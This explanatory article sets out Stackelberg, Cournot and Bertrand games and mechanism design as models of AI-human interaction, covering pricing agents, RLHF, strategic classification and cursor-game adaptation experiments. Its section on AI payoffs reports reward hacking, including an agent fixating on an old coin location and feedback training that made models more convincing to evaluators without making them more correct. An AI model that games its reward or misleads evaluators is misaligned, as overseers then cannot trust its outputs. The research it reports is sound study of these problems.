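# Stackelberg, Cournot and Bertrand games and mechanism design as models of interaction between AI systems and people

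## What a game is, and how one is made into a model of people and AI systems

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first set it out in general form in 1944, and economists have since applied it to auctions, bargaining and markets with few sellers. In a Stackelberg game, one rival moves before the others. In a Cournot game, rivals choose quantities, and in a Bertrand game, they choose prices. Mechanism design is the study of how to write a game's rules. Researchers now use these four frameworks to describe how AI systems interact with people and with each other, to train models, and to build tests for them.

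### Players, strategies and payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses a river crossing to distinguish games from ordinary decisions. One bridge is safe, another has falling rocks, and a third has cobras. A walker would take the safe bridge, but a fugitive with an armed pursuer waiting on the far bank cannot reason that way, because the pursuer would expect it. The fugitive's crossing is a game because the pursuer, unlike the rocks and cobras, anticipates the fugitive's plans.

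A game consists of the players, the actions open to each, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff for each player at every outcome. A payoff is a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. Often only the order of the payoffs matters, but when chance affects the outcome, their sizes matter too, because players then compare average payoffs. A strategy is a plan for what a player does in every situation that could arise in the game.

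Suppose two shops sell the same product and each uses software to set its price. Each program can keep the price high or cut it, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are from the prisoner's dilemma in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Shop A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps its price high | B cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its price high** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
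| **A cuts its price** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B keeps its price high, A earns 3 by doing the same and 5 by cutting its price. If B cuts its price, A earns 0 by keeping its price high and 1 by cutting. Cutting is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B because the payoffs are symmetric.

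A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, strategies a\* and b\* form an equilibrium if u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every strategy a open to player 1, and u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every strategy b open to player 2. In the table, the only equilibrium is for both shops to cut prices. Both would earn more if both charged high prices, but neither can bring that about by changing only its own price. Shoppers, who are not players in this game, are better off when both shops cut prices.

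Some games have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters who hunt the stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria. Other games have equilibria only when players choose their actions at random, with set probabilities.

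The existence of an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that players will reach it. Garrido-Merchán traces much confusion between economics and machine learning to this distinction. Game theorists treat an equilibrium as a state that would be consistent if players were in it, while machine-learning researchers tend to treat it as the state that training should reach. When several programs learn at once, each one's best response keeps changing as the others change, and they may never settle.

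### Order and repetition

Play is simultaneous when players choose without knowing each other's choices, and sequential when a later player sees what an earlier one did. Simultaneous choices can be made at different times. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two firms that set their marketing plans months apart are still playing a simultaneous game if neither knows the other's plan.

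The order of moves also changes what counts as a strategy. If shop B sees A's price first, B's strategy must specify what to do if A keeps its price high and what to do if A cuts, so B has four strategies instead of two. The result in the pricing table stays the same, because B cuts its price whatever A does, and A can work that out and cuts too.

The order of moves makes a large difference in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. When the drivers choose simultaneously, the game has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and another in which the second does, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. But if one driver visibly locks the steering wheel to go straight, the other gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and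 so swerves. Locking the wheel is a commitment, a strategy fixed in advance that others can see and rely on, and the driver who makes it gets 7.

Players in a repeated game, unlike those in a one-shot game, can base their actions on what happened in earlier rounds. If the same shops compete every week, for instance, one shop's strategy might be to keep its price high as long as its rival did so the week before. A price cut that raises profit today may then reduce profit later. How much that later loss matters depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts relative to this period's.

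### A market with one seller

One small market is enough to compare the Stackelberg, Cournot and Bertrand games. The price is P = 130 − Q, where Q is the total quantity on sale, and each unit costs 10 to make. Because demand and cost are the same in all three games, any difference in outcome comes from the rules.

Start with a single seller. Its profit is the margin on each unit times the number of units:

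profit = (P − 10) × Q = (120 − Q) × Q = 120Q − Q²

Selling more units lowers the price of every unit. The gain from extra sales and the loss from the lower price balance where the slope of the profit curve, 120 − 2Q, is zero. That gives a quantity of 60, a price of 70 and a profit of 60 per unit, or 3,600 in total. At 50 or 70 units, the total profit would be 3,500.

A monopolist with many small customers doesn't need game theory to choose its quantity, because it doesn't have to anticipate anyone's strategy. If a second seller enters and the two sell quantities q₁ and q₂, the first seller's profit becomes (120 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. If the first seller keeps selling 60 units and the second sells 20, the price falls to 40 and the first seller's profit falls to 2,400. To find its best quantity, the first seller now has to predict how much the second will sell.

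The monopoly price of 70 is what two such sellers would charge if they acted as one. The competitive benchmark is the price or quantity at the Nash equilibrium of the game played once. A price above that benchmark is supracompetitive.

### What each framework changes

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy first, and a follower sees it and responds. A company that releases a chatbot is in the leader's position, since its users learn how it behaves and adjust their questions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models AI providers and users this way because deployed systems have fixed parameters while people can adapt. *Advanced Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Multi-Agent AI Challenges* (2025) applies the game to security, where an AI system commits to a strategy and hostile users look for a way around it.

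In the basic Cournot and Bertrand games, rivals choose simultaneously, setting quantities in Cournot and prices in Bertrand. In a Cournot game, a strawberry grower might decide how many crates to pick for Saturday's market while planning software decides for the farm next door, and the price depends on how much fruit reaches the market. In a Bertrand game, an online shop owner might set prices by hand while a competitor's AI agent sets its own, and buyers go where it is cheaper. Chen, Hansen and Lu observe in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that pricing agents are already in commercial use.

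In mechanism design, the designer chooses the rules of the game. Suppose a company asks several groups of users to rate its chatbot's answers and will train the next version on the ratings. Each group knows its own preferences, called its type, but the company does not. A group that wants the model to favour its preferences has a reason to exaggerate them. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of mechanism design as much as of optimisation. The company needs a mechanism, a set of rules that turns reports into outcomes, under which honest rating is each group's best choice. Such a mechanism is called incentive compatible.

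### AI systems as players

Most of the AI players in this research are LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a vast body of text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model reads a description of the situation and writes an action, then the software carries out the action and includes the result in the next description. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe agents as models that use tools such as memory and a web browser to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. In a pricing simulation that Chen and colleagues report, two agents post prices, observe the quantities sold and the profits, and post again. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during such a run, while the text the model reads changes from round to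 round.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these picks to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In the usual formula, people prefer the answer whose score is higher by d with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so equal scores give 50% and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its starting point. Some variants have no reward model, and others replace some of the human judgments with written principles and AI feedback. For mathematics and code,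 an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward.

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these may be the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, and the choice among them matters a great deal in a game. For example, a pricing agent that keeps its prices high may be perfectly aligned with the shop's owner but bad for everyone who buys there. It is also not enough for each system to serve its own side well. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,535 test scenarios built on two-player games, is based on the observation that competent, well-intentioned agents can still produce disasters between them.

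### Three meanings of an AI system's payoff

With a shop owner, it is usually safe to write profit in the table. For an AI system there are three candidates.

One is a written objective, which tells the agent to maximise profit or describes a situation in which some outcomes are plainly better than others. In one scenario from Cobben and colleagues, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or press ahead, while a rival state faces the same choice. The text describes four outcomes, from a decisive edge to being left exposed, which rank in the same order as those in the pricing table above.

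Another is the training reward. In Garrido-Merchán's dictionary between the two fields, the payoff of a one-shot game is the reward for a single step of training. This match is exact during training, but after release the system generally receives no reward and has only the habits it learned in training.

The remaining candidate is the set of preferences that an observer infers from the system's choices. Economists have worked this way since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed defining utility by what an agent consistently acts to bring about. This definition lets the theory cover a firm or a bee as well as a person. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models menus of investments that differed in expected return and risk, and had each model answer with a single letter. All twelve were risk-averse, to degrees that varied by developer.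 Their rankings were mostly consistent, but the value a model attached to an option could change if the option was moved to another place in the menu, or if a third option was added that was worse than one of the others in every respect. Preferences this sensitive to layout are an unreliable basis for a payoff table, at least where two options are close in value.

The three can differ. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Its choices revealed a preference for the place, even though the reward had been for the coin. In another experiment, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

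The second failure is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for the real goal but does poorly on the goal itself. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) repeats a formal test from 2022, by which a stand-in reward is hackable if it ever ranks one way of behaving above another that is truly better. Few reward models could avoid being hackable by this test, since each is an approximation fitted to a limited set of human judgments, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that models in training often learn to exploit the flaws. Asking a model about its preferences does not solve the problem because, according to work cited in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's stated preferences do not always predict its behavior.

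The gap can reverse the model's prediction. Suppose that each program in the two-shop example actually values the sum of both profits. If B keeps its price high, A's payoff is now 6 if it does the same and 5 if it cuts. If B cuts, A's payoff is 5 if it keeps its price high and 2 if it cuts. Keeping the price high is the best response in both cases, so the equilibrium moves from both shops cutting to both keeping their prices high, even though the profits in the table are unchanged.

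Real models span this whole range. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios of Cobben and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 took the action that was best for both sides together 98% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Grok's usual choice was the best response under the written payoffs. Claude's choices don't establish that it was maximising the joint total, because a model that was agreeable by habit and ignored the payoffs would choose the same way. Chen and colleagues found something like this in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose choices in games of trust and cooperation hardly responded to the payoffs. They call such assistants "nice but naïve". Detecting this required more than one set of payoffs, and they ran each game with six.

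## Stackelberg games: one side commits, the other responds

In the game of chicken, a driver who locks the steering wheel gains by committing first. In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed the same kind of advantage in a market where one firm fixes its quantity before its rival does.

### Two levels of choice

The follower sees the leader's action x and chooses the action y that maximises its own payoff, u_F(x, y). Call this best response y\*(x). The leader can work out y\*(x) for every x, so it chooses the x that maximises u_L(x, y\*(x)). The resulting pair of strategies is a Stackelberg equilibrium. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) models regulators and AI companies this way and describes the leader's strategy as "the best response to the best response". Unlike a player at a Nash equilibrium, who takes the other's strategy as given,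 a Stackelberg leader accounts for how its action changes the follower's.

Several responses can be equally good for the follower but differ in value to the leader, so the model needs a rule for ties. Under the strong, or optimistic, rule, the follower picks the response that is best for the leader. Under the weak, or pessimistic, rule, it picks the one that is worst for the leader. Zhang and colleagues use the strong rule. The weak rule suits hostile followers. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026) studies how a group of drones can hem in a hijacked drone, and assumes the worst case for the defenders.

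### The market with a leader

In the market from the previous section, the price is 130 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 10 to make. Suppose one seller commits to a quantity q₁, and a second seller sees it and chooses q₂. To solve the game, work backwards from the follower's choice. Its profit is (120 − q₁ − q₂) × q₂, which is highest where the slope, 120 − q₁ − 2q₂, is zero:

q₂ = 60 − q₁/2

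For every two units the leader adds, the follower drops one. Putting this response into the leader's profit gives

(120 − q₁ − (60 − q₁/2)) × q₁ = 60q₁ − q₁²/2

The slope is now 60 − q₁, so the leader sells 60 units and the follower sells 30. The price is 40, and the profits are 1,800 and 900. Other quantities earn the leader less:

| Leader sells | Follower responds with | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
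|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 35 | 45 | 1,750 | 1,225 |
| **60** | **30** | **40** | **1,800** | **900** |
| 70 | 25 | 35 | 1,750 | 625 |

The first row is also the outcome of the Cournot game.

Once the follower has settled on 30 units, the leader would like to break its commitment, because its best response is 45 units, which would raise its profit to 2,025. But if the follower expected this, it would sell 37.5 units and the leader would earn only about 1,688, so the leader gains from being unable to change its quantity.

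The follower could threaten to sell 60 units whatever the leader does. If both sold 60, the price would fall to 10 and neither would make any profit. Working backwards rules this threat out, because a follower facing 60 units earns 900 by selling 30 and nothing by selling 60.

### Committing to a random strategy

A leader can also commit to probabilities and let chance pick the action. The example below is from the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, with the leader's payoff listed first.

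| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets one more from U than from D, whatever the follower does. So if the two choose simultaneously, the leader plays U, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to D, the follower's best response is R, and the leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader commits to playing U with probability p, and the follower knows p but not which action will be drawn. The follower expects a payoff of p from L and 1 − p from R, so R is a best response when p is at most one half. While the follower plays R, the leader expects 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so it wants p as large as possible. An even mix gives the leader 2.5. Above one half, the follower switches to L and the leader gets at most 1.

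If the leader plays U exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent between L and R, so the leader expects 2.5 only under the strong rule. Under the weak rule, the follower would play L and the leader would expect 0.5. The leader can avoid this risk by playing U 49% of the time, which makes R strictly better for the follower and reduces the leader's expected payoff only slightly, to 2.49.

The same procedure works in larger games. For each action of the follower, an algorithm finds the leader's best mix among those that make that action a best response, and it keeps the best of these mixes. Each step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) also explains why the option to commit to a mix can't hurt the leader under the strong rule. The leader could always commit to its part of a Nash equilibrium, and the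 follower would then have a best response that leaves the leader at least as well off as in the equilibrium. Committing to a single action can leave the leader worse off, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who commits to rock loses to paper.

The best-known use of mixed commitment is patrol scheduling. Suppose one patrol boat can guard only one of two docks at a time. An attacker gains 3 by striking dock A when it is unguarded, 1 by striking dock B when it is unguarded, and nothing by striking a guarded dock. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the boat always guards A, an attacker who has watched it strikes B and gains 1. If the boat guards A on a randomly chosen three-quarters of days and B on the rest, the attacker expects to gain 0.75 at either dock. The US Federal Air Marshals, who ride on passenger flights, have used a scheduling program built on such a model,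 and Zhang and colleagues cite it as a success.

A defender may not know whether attackers have studied the schedule, but in many security games this doesn't matter. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* recounts a proof that the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, provided that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set.

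### Announcing a rule

In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader announces a rule that determines its action from the follower's. The follower then acts, and the rule fixes the leader's move. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I*, give road tolls and electricity prices as applications. They illustrate the idea with a game in which each player chooses a number and wants a low cost:

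leader's cost = (u_F − 5)² + u_L²

follower's cost = u_L² + u_F² − u_L × u_F

The leader's ideal outcome is to choose 0 while the follower chooses 5, which makes the leader's cost zero. If the leader commits to 0, however, the follower also chooses 0, and the leader's cost is 25. The leader's best fixed number is 2, to which the follower responds with 1, for costs of 20 to the leader and 3 to the follower. The leader can do better by announcing the rule u_L = 2u_F − 10. The follower's cost then becomes 3u_F² − 30u_F + 100, which is lowest at u_F = 5, and the rule sets the leader's number to 0. The leader gets its ideal outcome, and the follower's cost rises from 3 to 25.

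A rule can be equally powerful in the market. The leader might announce that it will sell 60 units if the second seller stays out and 120 otherwise. Any sale by the second seller would then push the price below the cost of 10, so it stays out, and the leader earns the monopoly profit of 3,600. This works only if the second seller believes the leader would sell 120 units at a loss.

A deployed chatbot resembles a rule more than a fixed action, because its answer depends on what the user types. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) includes a model in which a machine announces a policy and a person responds to it. If some policy can make the machine's preferred outcome the person's best response, the equilibrium is the machine's best outcome in the whole game, and the person may be much worse off. Groot and colleagues point out that contract theory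 usually lets the follower reject a bad offer, while the basic reverse Stackelberg game does not. A game that allows rejection is a better model of a chatbot that people can stop using.

### Commitments that the follower sees poorly

All of these results assume that the follower sees and believes the commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage. A small game from Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, illustrates the reasoning. Each of two sellers can sell a little or a lot, and the leader's payoff is again listed first.

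| | Follower sells a little | Follower sells a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader sells a lot** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader sells a little** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader sells a lot, the follower responds by selling a little, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, the leader does better by selling a little whatever the follower does, so it sells a little, the follower sells a lot, and the leader gets 3.20.

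Now suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader sells a lot, it will treat any other report as an error and keep selling a little. But then the leader can secretly sell a little and collect 6.40, so the follower's certainty was misplaced. When both players use only fixed actions, the only remaining equilibrium is the same outcome as when the follower sees nothing, so the leader loses its advantage.

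In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that the result depends on ruling out random strategies. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader sells a lot 99% of the time. A report that the leader sold little is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it and responds by selling a lot about half the time. This is just enough to deter the leader from selling little more than 1% of the time. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, close to the 4.80 it would get with perfect observation. When Huck and Müller had students play the game, experienced players moved towards the leader's preferred outcome at both 1% and 10% noise.

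Other papers also find that the value of commitment is fragile but can be restored. *The Fragility of Commitment* replaces noise with a small cost of observing the leader's move. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't check, so the leader is free to do something else, and commitment loses its value again. The value returns if the players are somewhat less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower in a contest pay for a more precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. With several leaders and followers, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, show that for almost all payoffs, small noise leaves at least one of the original equilibrium outcomes nearly unchanged, though it may not be the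 one the leader wants. Bagwell's objection is strongest when the follower is so confident in its prediction that it ignores what it sees. The leader keeps most of its advantage against ordinary followers who mostly trust what they observe.

### Who commits between people and AI systems

A company that releases a model with fixed weights is a plausible leader, but its users, the followers, don't see the weights. They see a sample of answers, which vary from one attempt to the next, and careful testing takes time. Their observations are therefore noisy and take effort to obtain, as in the models above. The commitment also lasts only until the company replaces the model.

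A published policy on how a model will behave is easier to read, but it usually leaves the company some discretion. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit to a set of actions without fixing one of them. In the running market, a binding promise to sell at least 60 units is as good for the leader as a promise to sell exactly 60, because the leader would only want to deviate by selling less. A promise to sell at most 60 is useless, since the leader can still cut its quantity to 45. By the same reasoning, a policy influences users only if it rules out something the company would otherwise be tempted to do.

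The person can also be the leader. If someone always skips long videos or rejects every suggestion on the first try, a recommendation system's best response is to adapt to that habit. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which a program that adjusted almost instantly ended up as the follower, with the human player as leader. Zhang and colleagues also allow either the regulator or the AI company to lead, with one arrangement for civil uses and the other for military and safety-critical ones.

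### Strategic classification

Many organisations use a trained classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to decide whom to admit, hire or lend to. Once applicants know which traits improve their chances, they can change the information the classifier receives. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents could respond by filling the attic with books nobody reads.

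Hardt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier f. The other, Contestant, represents the applicants and may change their features after seeing f. Changing an applicant's features from x to y costs c(x, y). Rejection counts as −1 and acceptance as +1, so a rejected applicant gains 2 by being accepted and changes features only if reaching an accepted point costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for the applicants' original features.

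Suppose a university wants applicants whose true score is above 70, and each extra point on the application takes 0.2 units of effort or tutoring. If admission is worth 2 units to an applicant, they will add up to 10 points to pass. With a published pass mark of 70, everyone with a true score above 60 gets in. With a mark of 80, only those above 70 do. An applicant at 75 spends 1 unit to gain the missing 5 points, while an applicant at 65 would need 3 units and gives up. The higher mark admits exactly the qualified applicants, but those with true scores between 70 and 80 now have to spend money or effort to get in.

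Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted threshold of this kind is optimal for separable costs, where the cost of a change depends only on the difference between a value for the end point and a value for the starting point. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal threshold from a sample of labelled cases. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only slightly and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong. For general costs, they show that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result by showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, it is intractable to find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small change would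 improve.

Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the classifier secret an unreliable alternative because details leak and outsiders can infer the criteria from past decisions. A harder problem is that their own approach needs a reasonable estimate of how much money or effort it takes to game the classifier. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) notes that such models typically assume that people understand the system equally well and respond to it rationally, and suggests that language models may change who can respond effectively.

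A shifted pass mark works less well when some applicants can inflate their scores more easily than others. Suppose that some applicants have an AI writing tool that halves their cost to 0.1 a point, so they can add almost 20 points. With the mark at 80, they get in with true scores above 60, while everyone else still needs a true score above 70. Raising the mark to 90 would keep out the unqualified tool users, but it would also keep out qualified applicants without the tool who score between 70 and 80. If the university can't tell who has the tool, no single mark is right for both groups.

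*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyzes this problem for an employer who commits to a hiring rule. The employer can see qualifications and work history but has to judge other qualities from materials such as cover letters. Applicants can polish these materials, and only they know how hard this is for them. As applicants with the same qualifications differ more in how easily they can polish, the best rule for society approaches hiring on qualifications and work history alone. This result takes into account every possible rule, including rules that hire at random with set probabilities. The proof assumes that, among applicants with the same record, skill at polishing is unrelated to the hidden qualities. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers and applicants most, which would break that assumption.

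Written materials keep some value as long as the differences in ability remain finite. To capture that value, Qian and Yu propose hiring applicants with strong records directly and letting some of those who would otherwise miss out qualify through a demanding report. This achieves nearly all of the remaining gain and spares most of those hired the effort of polishing. An employer that cares only about the quality of its hires has no reason to consider that effort. In one of their cases, such an employer's best rule can lead it to hire exactly the people it would have chosen from their records alone, while applicants put almost as much effort into polishing as the job is worth to them.

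## People and adaptive machines: which side ends up leading

Stackelberg's model fixes in advance who leads and who follows. When a person and a program keep adjusting to each other, nobody assigns these roles, and either side can end up leading. To study how this happens, Benjamin Chasnov, Lillian Ratliff and Samuel Burden had people play one simple game against three kinds of learning program in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, and compared the outcomes with the game's equilibria.

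### The game on the screen

The researchers recruited 60 people online, 20 for each program. Each person saw a black bar on a screen and tried to keep it as small as possible by moving a cursor left or right. The cursor's position set the person's action h, between −1 and 1. The program chose a number m, which the person never saw. Both numbers affected the height of the bar, through the person's cost:

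person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

The program had a different cost to minimise:

program's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The program could observe h and compute its own cost, but it had no access to the person's cost. The researchers chose the two formulas so that the outcomes game theory predicts would lie well apart. Putting the predicted actions into the formulas gives these costs:

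| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures (explained below) | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Program's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### A program that adjusts its action

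The simplest program used gradient descent, repeatedly moving m in the direction that lowered its cost. Its best response to any h was m = h, so each step closed a fraction α of the gap between m and h. At 60 steps a second, closing half the gap takes almost four seconds with α = 0.003 and about a ninth of a second with α = 0.1. With α = 1 the program copied the person immediately, and with α = 0 it stayed at −0.2, its action at the Nash equilibrium. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α.

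People settled near the Nash equilibrium when the program kept its action fixed, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader when it copied them instantly. Between these extremes, play shifted from the first equilibrium towards the second as the program adapted faster. At both extremes, people's average action did not differ significantly from the predicted equilibrium (p = 0.20 and p = 0.49) and was far from the other one. The faster program was therefore better for the person, and in theory no worse for the program.

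A fast program ends up as the follower because the person sees its reaction almost at once. When the cursor moves, the new height of the bar already includes the program's response, so the person is in effect looking for the lowest bar along the line m = h. With a slow program, the person judges the new height before the program has responded. Two players who both used gradient descent would settle at the same point at any speed, so people must have been doing something else. In a simulation that reproduced the shift, the simulated person tries a nearby position and gives the program time to react before comparing the costs.

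The two extremes, in which the program is either frozen or copying, are also the easiest cases because the person only has to find the lowest point of a fixed curve. People did this within 40 seconds without knowing the formula.

### A program that models the person

The second program set its action from the person's using the rule m = L × h. The slope L determines how strongly the program reacts. It started at 1, so the program at first copied the person's action. Each round had two 20-second trials. In one, the program followed its current rule, and in the other it added a small constant to m. The program estimated how the person reacts to it by comparing how far h moved with how far m moved. Such an estimate is called a conjecture.

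Against a copying program, an ideal player lowers h by 0.2 for every unit that m rises. The program's best rule against this reaction has a slope of about 1.17. But an ideal player reacts more strongly to the steeper rule, lowering h by 0.35 per unit, which raises the program's best slope to about 1.26. The process settles at a slope of 1.35 for the program and −0.54 for the person. This is a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Bowley in 1924. Each side's conjecture about how the other reacts is correct, and its rule is the best one given that conjecture.

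After ten rounds, neither side's slope differed significantly from these predictions. The actions had moved towards the predicted point but stopped short, and they differed significantly from both that point and the Stackelberg equilibrium. The shift helped the person and hurt the program, whose predicted cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043. So the program did worse by modelling the person than by copying. Each new rule was the best response to the reaction the program had just measured, but the person's reaction changed as soon as the rule did.

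### A program that adjusts its rule

The third program adjusted its slope, L, without modelling the person. In each round it used the current slope in one trial and a slightly different slope in the other, then moved L in the direction that lowered its own cost. Over ten rounds, play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the program's optimum, where the program's cost is zero and the person's is 0.096 instead of 0.080.

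People in this experiment were still responding well to what they saw. If the program follows the rule m = L × h, the person's cost depends on h alone:

(1/2 − L/3 + 7L²/30) × h² + (2/15 − 22L/75) × h + 12/125

At L = 5/11, the middle term disappears, and the curve's lowest point is at h = 0. Suppose a person moves from there to h = −0.133, the best response to m = 0. If m stayed at 0, the person's cost would fall from 0.096 to 0.087. But the program's rule moves m to −0.061, and the cost rises to 0.103. Moving the cursor the other way also makes the bar taller. The person correctly picks the lowest of the bars that the program's rule makes available.

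This is the reverse Stackelberg game from the previous section, except that the program never announces its rule and the person discovers it by moving the cursor. The program leads because it waits for the person to settle before comparing slopes, while the person takes each slope as given. In the experiment with the copying program, the person waited for the program's reaction and took it into account.

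The evidence that play reached the program's optimum is weaker than the evidence that it moved towards it. The final actions and the program's final cost fell just short of differing significantly from the optimum (p = 0.06 to 0.07), and a test on 20 people can easily miss a small difference. The reported test statistics imply that the average person started near 0.2 and finished at about 0.04. The final slopes were still too steep, differing significantly from 5/11. In further experiments, play also moved towards the program's optimum each time Chasnov and colleagues changed the setup, by starting the program from a different slope, moving its optimum to nine different places, and replacing the quadratic costs with another type of formula.

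The program gained at the person's expense compared with a program that copies, but the person still did better than at the Nash equilibrium. The person did better only because of the formulas that happened to be used. The program's method ignores the person's cost, so with other formulas it could have left people much worse off.

A person who realised that the program was learning could resist by putting up with a taller bar for a few trials and reacting so that the slopes they disliked gave the program worse results. Chasnov and colleagues saw no such escalation and suggest that limited computing power on both sides may explain why. Participants also had little reason to try, because they were told to keep the bar small, were paid a flat two dollars, and finished in under 15 minutes. People probably differ in how well they could resist. *Belief over reward in human and AI competition* measured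 how well people form beliefs about an opponent's beliefs, and found that those who were better at this performed better, particularly in roles with more influence over the opponent.

### How speed and display change the outcome

In the bar game, each side chooses one number. In the 2024 experiments mentioned in the previous section, Isa and colleagues extended it so that the person moved a cursor in two dimensions and the program also chose two numbers. The program used gradient descent on its actions, and 30 people played each version. As in the one-number game, play ended near the Nash equilibrium when the program's learning rate was 0.001, near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading when it was 0.1, and about halfway between the two when it was 0.01. The program's cost was lowest at the middle rate because the researchers had placed its optimum exactly halfway between the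 two equilibria.

In other settings, problems can arise when both sides adapt at similar speeds. *Deep mechanism design* warns that if a planner revises its rules about as fast as people adapt to them, the rules always suit people's past behaviour, and learning may become unstable.

Isa and colleagues also changed what people could see. Another group saw a small heat map around the cursor instead of a circle whose size showed the current cost. Lighter dots marked where the cost would be lower. Play moved back towards the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the person. The heat map showed the costs that would apply if the program's action stayed the same, so someone who follows the lighter dots is responding to the program's current action and ignoring how it will react, as a player does at a Nash equilibrium. More information can make people worse off if it leaves out the other side's reaction.

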